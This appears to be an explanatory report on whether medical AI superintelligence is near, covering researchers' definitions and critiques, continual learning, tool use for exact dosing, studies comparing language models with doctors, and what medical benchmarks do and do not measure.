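Following patients over time and running experiments both depend on feedback that comes slowly in medicine, so the requirement about representation is easier to examine here. Reis-Filho and Chang argue that general training does not automatically pick out what matters in a tissue slide or a gene-activity map. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to recognise invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer, using the loss of both working copies of the CDH1 gene as the correct answer instead of a pathologist's label. The model classified the disease accurately. In some apparent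 mistakes, it predicted that the gene was inactive although the expected mutations were missing. The tumours in these cases were unusually likely to have lost the gene in another way, for instance through chemical changes that switch it off.

This is good evidence that the choice of training target matters, because a model trained to copy pathologists would have been less likely to single out those tumours. It is weaker evidence that the network itself needs a new design.

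The requirements for evaluations and a surrounding system also do not describe abilities of the model. Good evaluations let people find out whether a system works. For the surrounding system, Reis-Filho and Chang point to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds scientists for long periods and tolerates early failure. Its investigators produced breakthrough work at about twice the rate of equally accomplished scientists with conventional grants. That comparison is about how funders treat scientists, so it is only an analogy for software.

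Mullie's definition requires self-improvement, preservation of established knowledge and governance by physicians. To preserve knowledge, he would send anything that software can look up or calculate exactly through a mechanism that keeps it exact. He thinks language models alone cannot meet these requirements because they do not reliably learn from experience, cannot consistently follow exact instructions, and may solve a problem once and then fail on a nearly identical one. He gives no measured error rates, so readers cannot tell how often these failures happen or whether newer models do better.

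Even a system that learned perfectly would need physician governance. A change might improve average results for patients while making the system unsafe for one group, and somebody has to decide whether to keep it. The claims about self-improvement and exactness, by contrast, concern what models can do, and the evidence on these two abilities points in different directions.

### LeCun's world models and Sutskever's missing principle

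Two prominent AI researchers argue that intelligence in general will require new ideas. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), the company has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn to predict what happens next and choose actions based on those predictions. Health care is one of its target fields, and its first partner is the health AI company Nabla, which AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, co-founded.

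LeCun's preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model has to predict the next token itself. A JEPA turns each observation into a short list of numbers describing its main features, and predicts only those numbers. In a simple form, training reduces this loss:

loss = ‖ P(E(x), a) − E(y) ‖²

Here x is an observation, a is an action, and y is what the system observes afterwards. The network E extracts features from x and y, and the network P predicts the features of y from the features of x and the action. For example, x might be a chest X-ray, a an antibiotic, and y the X-ray a week later. Nobody can predict the exact grain of the second image, but the size of the infected area might be predictable. A well-known problem with this method is that the loss is also zero if E gives every image the same features, in which case the system has learned nothing.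 Developers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

LeCun has described the limits of language models in different ways. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as telling Wired that they will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". At a conference in June 2026 he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* also describes the launch of AMI Labs as a shift towards presenting world models as a complement to language models. But Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that in September he again called language models "not a viable path". More computation might eventually be enough if language models are only slow, but not if they are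 unviable. LeCun has not given a date for AMI's first world model, so there is not yet a medical result to compare with those of language models.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more concerned with how models learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every available problem and then make up more. He suspects that developers also, perhaps inadvertently, design practice tasks to resemble the tests they want models to do well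 on. This could explain why a model can pass hard tests yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and then bring back the first.

A medical model with a high score on every published exam might have the same weakness when it meets an unusual patient. Sutskever doubts that 100 times more scale would transform the models. According to CTech, he believes the solution is a fundamental machine learning principle that researchers have yet to discover. But he did not describe the principle to Patel, and the interview came before the large gains on hard general tests in 2026. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that raise money on the promise of an alternative to scaling.

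### Coordination as the missing idea

*The path to artificial superintelligence*, a July 2026 article from MIT Technology Review Insights, identifies coordination between AI systems as the missing ability. It opens with the example of a health system that has four AI agents, one each for symptoms, scheduling, insurance and pharmacy. The agents have different knowledge and objectives. They can exchange data, but they cannot coordinate a patient's care unless a human makes the decisions. Vijoy Pandey, who runs Cisco's Outshift unit, says that the intelligence already exists but the agents lack "connective tissue". Outshift's answer is a set of protocols, which it calls the Internet of Cognition, through which agents share goals, context and reasoning.

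The article is marketing. According to the notice at the end, which Basira's repost reproduces, the magazine's custom content unit produced it and the editorial staff did not write it. It quotes only Pandey and ends by directing readers to Outshift's website. The magazine labels *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), which the same unit made with the chip designer Arm, as "Sponsored". Outshift has also run a similar health care example on Axios, in *AI's next leap*.

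Pandey reports that in Outshift's internal tests, unstructured groups of agents reached a decision in about a third of 14 scenarios. A protocol that made them declare a goal, point out missing information and resolve conflicts before acting raised this to 93%. These figures don't show whether the decisions were good. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises another Outshift experiment, in which 75% of debates among a group of coding agents ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Accuracy was 98% when the agents misread each other once in a session, 81% when they did so twice and 16% when they did so three times. Both experiments come from a company with a product to sell, and neither involved patients.

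In the health care example, a protocol can give the pharmacy agent the insurance agent's objective, but it cannot settle which objective should take priority. If an insurer has stopped paying for a drug the patient needs, the two sides may understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

### Three meanings of "conceptual advance"

These writers ask for different kinds of new idea, and the difference affects how far they actually disagree with supporters of scaling.

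| Kind of advance | What changes | Example | Who calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | The structure of the network | A JEPA in place of a language model | LeCun |
| New training signal | What training rewards or asks the network to predict | The state of a gene instead of a pathologist's label | Reis-Filho and Chang; Sutskever, in part |
| New machinery around the model | Memory, tools and checks, with the model's parameters unchanged | A protocol for coordinating agents | Mullie; Reis-Filho and Chang; Pandey |

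Some proposals belong in more than one row. JEPA changes the training signal as well as the architecture, and Reis-Filho and Chang also want new kinds of model for patients' histories and for cause and effect.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning shows why the distinction matters. Developers of reasoning models kept the basic network design of earlier language models but changed the training signal by adding rewards for solutions that passed an automatic check. This progress therefore did not require a new architecture, though it arguably required a new training signal.

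Supporters of scaling can claim the same success, because Amodei counts reinforcement learning as one of the things to scale. Sutskever told Patel that he "wouldn't even call it scaling", and that when somebody finds a new way to train models, the line between scaling and using resources better becomes "a little bit ambiguous". Amodei and Sutskever disagree about this episode mainly because they use the word "scaling" differently.

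A stricter test is whether more computation alone would eventually have produced the same ability. Sutskever's example of a better method is a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether an attempt is going well. If a model makes a fatal mistake at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step solution, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no signal until the end. A value function that spots the problem at step 2,000 lets the model abandon the attempt after a fifth of the work. Sutskever thinks that anything a value function can do is possible without one, "just more slowly". By the stricter test, a value function therefore saves computation but isn't a conceptual advance. A large enough saving can still determine whether anyone can afford to train the model.

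The two camps disagree least about whether a model needs software around it. The general models in the NYU Langone study used search tools, so even a developer that relies on scaling sells a model with added software. The camps disagree about how much that software adds, and the evidence on this has changed since Microsoft's first paper. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports on a newer study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's orchestrator, published in *Science*. MAI-DxO raised GPT-5's accuracy on difficult cases by only about four points, from 78.9%, and lowered the cost by about $3,000 per case. It raised the accuracy of the more recent GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model tested, from 46.4% to almost 69%.

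The GPT-5.5 result contradicts the idea that orchestration always matters less as models improve. But GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 when each worked alone with a short, plain prompt, so some of its gain from orchestration may reflect a weak baseline. In emergency department cases, GPT-5.5 got about 85% right with or without the orchestrator. Punto Informatico attributes most of the overall improvement to better underlying models.

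*Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists continual learning, modelling the outside world, decision-making and creating new concepts as weaknesses of current models. According to the report, researchers disagree on whether developing existing architectures can fix these weaknesses.

Even if a new architecture is necessary, it may not be far away. If Anyone Builds It's *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* argues that researchers will probably overcome the remaining obstacles, because they have overcome others before and the field has many more researchers than in 2012. But a larger field produces more new ideas only if enough people in it are looking for them, and Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing.

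### Continual learning

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without loss of earlier abilities. Doctors do it throughout their careers. Sutskever thinks it should change what people mean by superintelligence. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him saying that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines building a "super intelligent 15-year-old" who is eager but knows very little. A medical version would start like a student and become an expert by working on the wards.

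Current models do not work this way because their parameters stay fixed in use. The obvious remedy is to keep training them, but a network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it knew, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with two parameters is enough to show why. Suppose its prediction is

prediction = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

and both parameters start at 1. In an old case, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the model gets right. In a new case, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the right answer is 0, but the model predicts 1. Training on the new case alone can change only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero. So w₁ falls to 0 and the new case comes out right, but the model now predicts 1 for the old case. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 would get both cases right, and training on both together would find those values.

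Developers can keep a model from forgetting by mixing old material into the new training, but this takes a lot of computation when the model learned from trillions of tokens. It also produces a new version only every few months, so the model would not learn right away from a patient seen that morning.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reports partial progress on teaching a model new facts without erasing old ones. After ordinary training on new facts, the model's score on general-knowledge questions it could answer before fell by 89%. With a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71%. With the paper's own method, which changes only the few memory slots most specific to each new fact, it fell by 11%, and the model learned just as many of the new facts. An 11% loss after one round of learning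 would still be serious in a hospital, where a model might go through hundreds of rounds.

The other result is *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), in which a model learned to write its own training notes from a passage. After training on the notes, it correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without seeing it, up from 32.7%. As it learned more passages, it became worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

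The alternative is to leave the parameters unchanged and store experience outside the model. Amodei suggests that a million tokens of temporary memory may be enough. If each patient takes up one letter of 1,000 tokens, that holds 1,000 patients, which a doctor who sees 20 a day would reach in ten working weeks. Real records are usually much longer. An orchestrator can get around the limit by saving notes and retrieving only the relevant ones, and Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's own software suggests this can be very effective. But those puzzles are much shorter than a patient's treatment, which can last for decades.

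External memory, which Reis-Filho and Chang call "a searchable log, not a memory", has two weaknesses. Retrieval works only when the system can tell which notes are relevant. The system also has to reason from the few similar cases it finds, whereas a dermatologist who has seen thousands of rashes recognises the next one without recalling any particular patient.

The other is that the system has to shorten its notes to stay within its limits. According to Reis-Filho and Chang, the first things it drops are often those science most needs, such as caveats and experiments that found nothing. They would forbid the system to compress its hypothesis, constraints or stopping rule.

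Memory that works well creates a different danger. Mullie points out that a mistake by today's models often disappears at the end of the conversation, but in a system that learns, it can become part of the tools, rules and training data for everything that follows. If a system saves 100 lessons a week and 99% of them are correct, after a year it will have saved 52 wrong ones, which it will keep applying until somebody finds them. One doctor's wrong lesson harms only that doctor's patients, but a shared memory could spread it to every hospital that uses the system.

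Reis-Filho and Chang therefore want every memory to have a version number and a source, and they want people to be able to retire it. They warn that otherwise nobody could reproduce a system's results in July if it had silently learned between March and June.

Regulators can partly accommodate software that changes. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for a company that expects to retrain an image reader for a new brand of scanner, but much less well for a system that decides for itself what to learn, because nobody can describe its changes in advance.

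The case for continual learning in medicine is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A system that answers questions could get by with frequent new versions and up-to-date guidelines. One that manages a patient for years, or notices a new side effect before anyone has published it, has to retain what it learns. Current models do this poorly, and as of 2026 it is unclear whether better external memory will be enough or whether the models' parameters have to change.

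### Exact calculation

Exactness is a much easier problem. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and the patient weighs 70 kg, the dose is 15 × 70 = 1,050 mg, and the calculation requires no judgment. But a language model produces the answer by assigning probabilities to tokens, so there is usually some chance that it will write a different number.

Suppose a model calculates doses correctly 99.5% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. A hospital that ran 10,000 such calculations a day would get about 50 wrong doses. More training could reduce the error rate, but a tenfold reduction would still leave about five wrong doses a day.

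In this case, the premise that more of the same training will not fully supply the ability is correct, but a calculator solves the problem without a new architecture or training signal. The model can already write requests to other software, so it sends "15 × 70" to the calculator, which returns 1,050 every time. Mullie's design centres on the same division of labour, with the language model interpreting the problem and fixed software doing the calculation. Of the three meanings of conceptual advance, the calculator fits machinery, but it is not a new idea.

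The calculator removes only arithmetic errors. If half of the model's mistakes came from multiplying wrongly and half from misreading the patient's weight, the error rate would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. If a scale gave the same patient's weight as 154 pounds, the model could mistake the figure for kilograms and request 15 × 154, and the calculator would return 2,310 mg, more than twice the correct dose. Software can catch many of these mistakes by checking units and refusing doses above a maximum. The maximum matters even when the arithmetic is right, because doctors normally limit a single adult dose of paracetamol to 1,000 mg and the calculation for this patient gives 1,050 mg.

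The model must still recognise that a question has an exact answer, choose the right formula and find the right inputs. A patient with kidney failure may need a lower dose, for example, but a calculator won't adjust for this unless the model or a doctor checks kidney function. Supporters of scaling expect larger models to get better at these judgements, which are also where the poor generalisation that worries Sutskever would do the most harm.

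## Do current models already outperform doctors?

In most comparisons published since 2024, language models have outscored doctors on the same cases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight of these studies, and the model scored higher in all eight. But most of the doctors were generalists, and no model cared for a real patient in any of the studies.

### From written cases to hospital records

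Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials with OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through six diagnostic vignettes based on real patients, and a randomly chosen group could use the model. Doctors without it scored 74% on a scale that graded their reasoning, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The second trial, in 2025, tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care, using five vignettes that released information in stages. Doctors without GPT-4 scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

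Brodeur and colleagues reported similar comparisons in *Science* in 2026, between more than 100 doctors and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning and the doctors scored 74%. On management reasoning, the model scored 89% and the doctors 34%. The doctors' scores are almost the same as in Goh's trials. If the cases were also similar, replacing GPT-4 with a newer model widened the model's lead in management reasoning from 8 points to 55.

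One of Brodeur's six experiments used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model received the notes a triage nurse makes when a patient arrives, such as vital signs and a basic history. It gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two attending doctors. With so few cases, chance could move each figure by about 10 points in either direction, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

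The doctors also tried to identify which diagnoses came from the AI. One was right 15% of the time and the other 3%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so they presumably answered "can't tell" in most cases.

The most realistic of the eight studies tested a system that has to gather its own information. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave it 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records. Inside its simulated hospital record, MIRA has more than 85,000 options to choose from:

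1. It questions a simulated patient by text chat. A second language model plays the patient and answers only from the history in the original notes.
2. It requests the findings of a physical examination and orders blood tests, cultures and scans.
3. It interprets the results and makes a diagnosis.
4. It prescribes drugs, schedules procedures and decides whether to admit the patient.

Doctors worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA matched the hospital's final diagnosis in 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two specialists. (The press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), wrongly attributes the 78.1% to six physicians.) MIRA's lead over the specialists was largest in pancreatitis, where it got 95.2% right and they got 78.6%. In pancreatic cancer, MIRA did no better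 than the specialists.

Part of MIRA's lead may come from thoroughness. It requested a physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with about 88% for both groups of doctors. A doctor at a bedside would rarely skip the examination, so the simulation may have made the doctors look less thorough than they are.

When the researchers rephrased questions to the simulated patient, its answers stayed consistent in 99.4% of 622 pairs. It never revealed the diagnosis prematurely in 933 conversations, or in 880 attempts to trick it into doing so.

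A greater weakness is that every patient had one of eight diseases, so the results cannot show how MIRA would handle the rest of emergency medicine or people with nothing seriously wrong. The Decoder reports that MIRA missed no patient who needed admission, but a system that admitted everyone would also miss none. Ferber's team also could not rule out that the models had seen MIMIC-IV during training, and found that a small share of MIRA's recommendations departed from best practice.

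| Study | Task | Model and year of release | Doctors alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Six diagnostic vignettes | GPT-4, 2023 | 74% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Five management vignettes | GPT-4, 2023 | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2026 | 76 emergency patients at triage | o1-preview, 2024 | 55% and 50% | 67% |
| Ferber and colleagues, 2026 | 311 emergency cases in a simulated record | GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2024 | 78.1% and 71.1% | 87.8% |

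As of October 2026, GPT-4 is three and a half years old and o1-preview is two. Developers have released much stronger models since, so a current model would probably score higher on the same cases than the models in these studies did.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, the leading ones from six companies in November 2025. On 90 exam-style questions, the models as a group got 85 right and a panel of five physicians got 77. The difference was not statistically significant, because the study was too small to detect gaps under about 14 points. The method also favoured the models. The same six models had written the questions and voted on which were valid, and the group got credit for a question if as few as three of them answered it correctly.

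### The vignette objection

Critics object that in a vignette somebody has already picked out the findings that matter, which leaves the model only the last and easiest part of diagnosis. They say training on medical text is ideal preparation for that part.

Some evidence supports them. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, cite research in which models' diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on vignettes to 62.7% when they had to get the information through a conversation. That drop is larger than most of the leads in the table. But doctors may also do worse in conversation, so they would come out ahead only if their accuracy fell much less than the models' did.

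The main reply is that models have also outperformed doctors on records that had not been cleaned up for an evaluation. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that Brodeur and colleagues used unmodified electronic records from several stages of emergency care, from triage to the decision to admit. MIRA had to ask its own questions and choose its own tests.

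This answers the complaint about tidying but only part of the broader objection. A triage note already contains a nurse's judgement of what matters. MIRA's simulated patient answered from a history that hospital staff wrote after asking their own questions, so it could not ramble, misremember or mention an important symptom only at the end. Ferber's team acknowledged that the simulated patient's answers may have been more structured than those of real emergency patients.

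The format also puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because neither study let them see the patient. To find out which is better at the whole task, researchers would have to let the model and the doctor each interview the same new patients before anyone else had written about them.

Brodeur's study also did not test image reading, since o1-preview received only text. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpreted the same head scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The two conditions need very different treatment, since drugs that dissolve a clot can make a bleed worse. When the models graded one another's answers, they disagreed about what the image showed. A single scan cannot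 establish an error rate, but the test shows that these models could make a catastrophic mistake when reading an image.

### Why doctors with AI can score lower than AI alone

Doctors who had a model's help might be expected to do at least as well as the model. Three of the eight studies tested this, including one by McDuff and colleagues (2025), in which 20 internists and a version of Google's PaLM 2 listed up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. The last column shows how much of the distance between doctors and the model the help closed:

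| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

The first result gets the most attention, but the third is almost its opposite. The difference may be because doctors can improve a treatment plan by adding the model's suggestions, but can improve a diagnosis only by giving up their own.

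A simplified example shows why the difficult part for a doctor using a model is giving up their own answer. Suppose the doctor is right for 70% of patients and the model for 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 patients, both are right for 63, only the model is right for 27, only the doctor is right for 7, and both are wrong for 3. A doctor who always accepts the model's answer is right for 90 patients. One who settles disagreements by tossing a coin is right for 80 (63 + 13.5 + 3.5).

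To beat the model, the doctor has to correct more mistakes among the 7 patients than they introduce among the 27. Even a doctor who corrected all 7 would have to accept the model's answer for more than 74% of the 27. Doctors who keep their own opinion unless something persuades them otherwise will therefore tend to do only a little better than they would without the model.

### The JAMA essay

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They claim that language models already outperform doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for "some,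 maybe many" clinical tasks by 2030, and that requiring a doctor to check its work will probably make the results worse.

Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results significantly worse than the AI's alone. They give two reasons for the worse results. The first is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even when they know it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is deskilling. Researchers have found that endoscopists who used AI to help with colonoscopies became less proficient.

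The essay also cites chess. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and by 2017 programs alone were better than the best teams of humans and programs. This history can support either side, because the best teams could still compete with programs alone for about 12 years after unaided humans could no longer beat them. If medicine followed the same course, teams of doctors and AI could remain the best choice well past 2030.

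The evidence against doctor-AI teams is also too weak to support the essay's conclusion. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which the essay cites, found that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two partners. Such a team may waste a doctor's time, but it isn't necessarily worse for the patient. Average accuracy could also hide the main benefit of a second reader. If a doctor causes ten small errors and prevents one death, the team will look worse on a test that counts every error equally.

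Emanuel's group acknowledges studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, for example on cases with atypical features. Instead of having doctors check every answer, a hospital could send them such cases and leave the rest to the model, so neither would need to overrule the other. The hospital would have to identify these cases in advance, which is difficult because atypical cases often look ordinary at first.

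John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the essay's conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which draws on an article in *Wired*. Emanuel replied that the essay is about four years from now, when AI will be much better. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but the essay also claims that AI is already ahead in five areas, which requires current evidence. Co-authors Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla have a financial interest in the essay's conclusion, since Vinod has invested in OpenAI and in the health AI company Curai Health, which Neal runs. The association represents doctors, so it also has an interest in keeping them in charge.

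### What medical benchmarks measure

Models do much better on medical exams than on tests that resemble medical work. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the American licensing exam, but 45% to 69% on practice-based tests and 40% to 50% on safety. They concluded that exam scores are a misleading measure of whether a model is ready for clinical use.

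These percentages cannot be compared as directly as the review suggests, because they come from different tests, and a low score may only mean that a test is hard. For example, generalist doctors got only 20% of Microsoft's SDBench cases right. The scores also go out of date quickly. Gong's team, which searched the literature up to August 2025, reported a score of 60% on HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the best model in the NYU Langone comparison of general and clinical systems scored 88.0% on a sample of 500 HealthBench prompts. Different judges graded the two sets of answers, so the gain is only approximate.

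The meaning of a high score depends on how the test awards points. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria that physicians helped to write, about ten for each conversation. One criterion might be that the answer tells a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. The test is good at checking whether an answer contains what doctors would want, but it gives no credit for a correct idea that none of the doctors thought of.

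NOHARM, by Wu and colleagues (2025), measures safety more directly. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by the benefit or harm each could do, with about three ratings per action. A model can fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one. The worst of the 31 models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, though no real patient followed the advice. Comparing the models' safety with doctors' also requires knowing how often doctors' own recommendations in these cases could cause severe harm.

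Models' safety scores were only moderately correlated with their scores on other AI and medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose the model with the best exam score could end up with one that is far from the safest.

SCT-Bench (McCoy et al., 2025) tests whether a model correctly revises its judgement when it gets new information. Each of its 750 questions describes a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, adds a new finding, and asks how much the finding should raise or lower confidence in that diagnosis or treatment. A model can score almost perfectly on medical exams and still do poorly on SCT-Bench.

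Experts often disagree about such questions, so the test compares each answer with the answers of an expert panel. In the usual method, an answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose six of ten experts think a finding makes a diagnosis slightly more likely, three think much more likely, and one thinks it makes no difference. These answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points, and the average expert on the panel earns

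0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77

A system that always picked the most popular answer would earn 1 and beat the average expert without knowing more than any of them, while one that correctly saw that the finding was irrelevant would earn 0.17. This scoring can identify a model with poor judgement, but not one with better judgement than the panel. NOHARM has the same limit because specialists decide which actions are harmful. Tests in which later events reveal the answer, as when surgery confirms a diagnosis, avoid this limit.

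Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports a related criticism from Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues. They argue that medical benchmarks draw on physicians' knowledge and so leave out much of what nurses and other staff know.

Newer benchmarks test longer pieces of work. PhysicianBench, by Liu and colleagues (2026), has 100 tasks in a simulated record system that require an average of 27 requests to other software. Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes about 76% of 27-step tasks (0.99^27). At 95% per step, it completes only 25%. A model could therefore answer single questions better than a doctor and still be unreliable on a whole case unless it notices and corrects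 its mistakes.

### Trials with real patients

Few researchers have measured what happens to patients. Gong and colleagues cite a review that found only 5% of 761 evaluations of medical language models used data from real patient care. According to Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, *Nature Medicine* has also warned that evidence of AI tools' value to patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce".

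The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o is the most informative so far. The tool improved clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not establish that it reduced treatment failures. Trials like this need to be very large when bad outcomes are rare. If AI prevented a quarter of treatment failures, reducing them from 2% to 1.5% of patients, a trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, as they did in Kenya, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

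Outcomes that change quickly are easier to study. The JAMA essay cites a 2023 randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using the AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted the dose. This is direct evidence that a machine can outperform ordinary care with real patients. But adjusting one drug using a measurement patients can take at home is a small part of medicine, and the AI's advantage may have come from being available every day.

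Results may also differ when patients use a model without a clinician. Whyte cited a February 2026 article that found most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot. Ranji, replying to the essay, calls for real-world comparisons of AI and clinicians that measure outcomes, safety, patients' experience and unintended consequences.

### What a test of medical superintelligence would have to show

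The *Nature Medicine* comment proposing a test of medical superintelligence treats current benchmarks as inadequate for that purpose. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the researchers want standardised, task-based tests that reflect the complexity of real clinical work to be in place before hospitals deploy such systems. The comment's supplement lists nine existing benchmarks that could supply some of the material, including NOHARM for safety, SCT-Bench for uncertainty, PhysicianBench for work in medical records and ReXrank for writing chest X-ray reports.

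Passing such a test would show superintelligence only if the doctors in the comparison were good enough. Most definitions require a system to beat the best people, while the eight studies in the supplement mostly report how it did against the average of a small group. Suppose a model outscores every one of 20 randomly chosen doctors. With 95% confidence, that shows only that no more than about 14% of all doctors are better than the model. The general formula is

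largest share of doctors who could still be better = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of doctors the model has beaten. Beating all of 100 doctors reduces the share to about 3%. About 300 doctors would be needed to show that the model is above the 99th percentile, the "Exceptional" level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are better. It would be cheaper to recruit the leading specialists for each type of case and let them consult colleagues and references as they normally do. A win against them would be much stronger evidence than a win against any number of generalists working alone.

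The existing results come closest to meeting Suleyman's definition, because it requires matching experts, not beating the best ones. MIRA outperformed four specialists, but only on eight diseases and in a simulation.

Reis-Filho and Chang's definition requires a system to produce new biomedical knowledge, which a fixed set of cases with known answers cannot test. Mullie's requires a system to learn from its failures, so a single test would not be enough. The system would have to take equivalent tests before and after a period of clinical work, and do better the second time without getting worse at anything it could do the first time.

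## Can medicine supply the feedback that training needs?

A system can learn from its failures only if someone or something identifies them. In mathematics and programming a computer can do this in seconds, and Reis-Filho and Chang think this is a large part of why AI excelled there first. They cite a version of Google's Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaEvolve, another Google system, which improved solutions to open mathematical problems and optimised algorithms that the company uses in its computing infrastructure. Failures are much harder and slower to identify in medicine, because doctors can measure only part of a patient's condition and the result that matters most may come years after the decision.

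### One loop with an automatic check

Suppose a developer trains a model on the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 467, and one round of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares the final number in each answer with 467. Two match and score 1, and the other six score 0.
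3. The program subtracts the average score, 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters in proportion, towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones.
5. The developer's software moves on to the next question.

Checking the answers requires no human reader and costs almost nothing, so a developer can do it millions of times. Wrong attempts do no harm, and training needs them because it works by comparing right answers with wrong ones.

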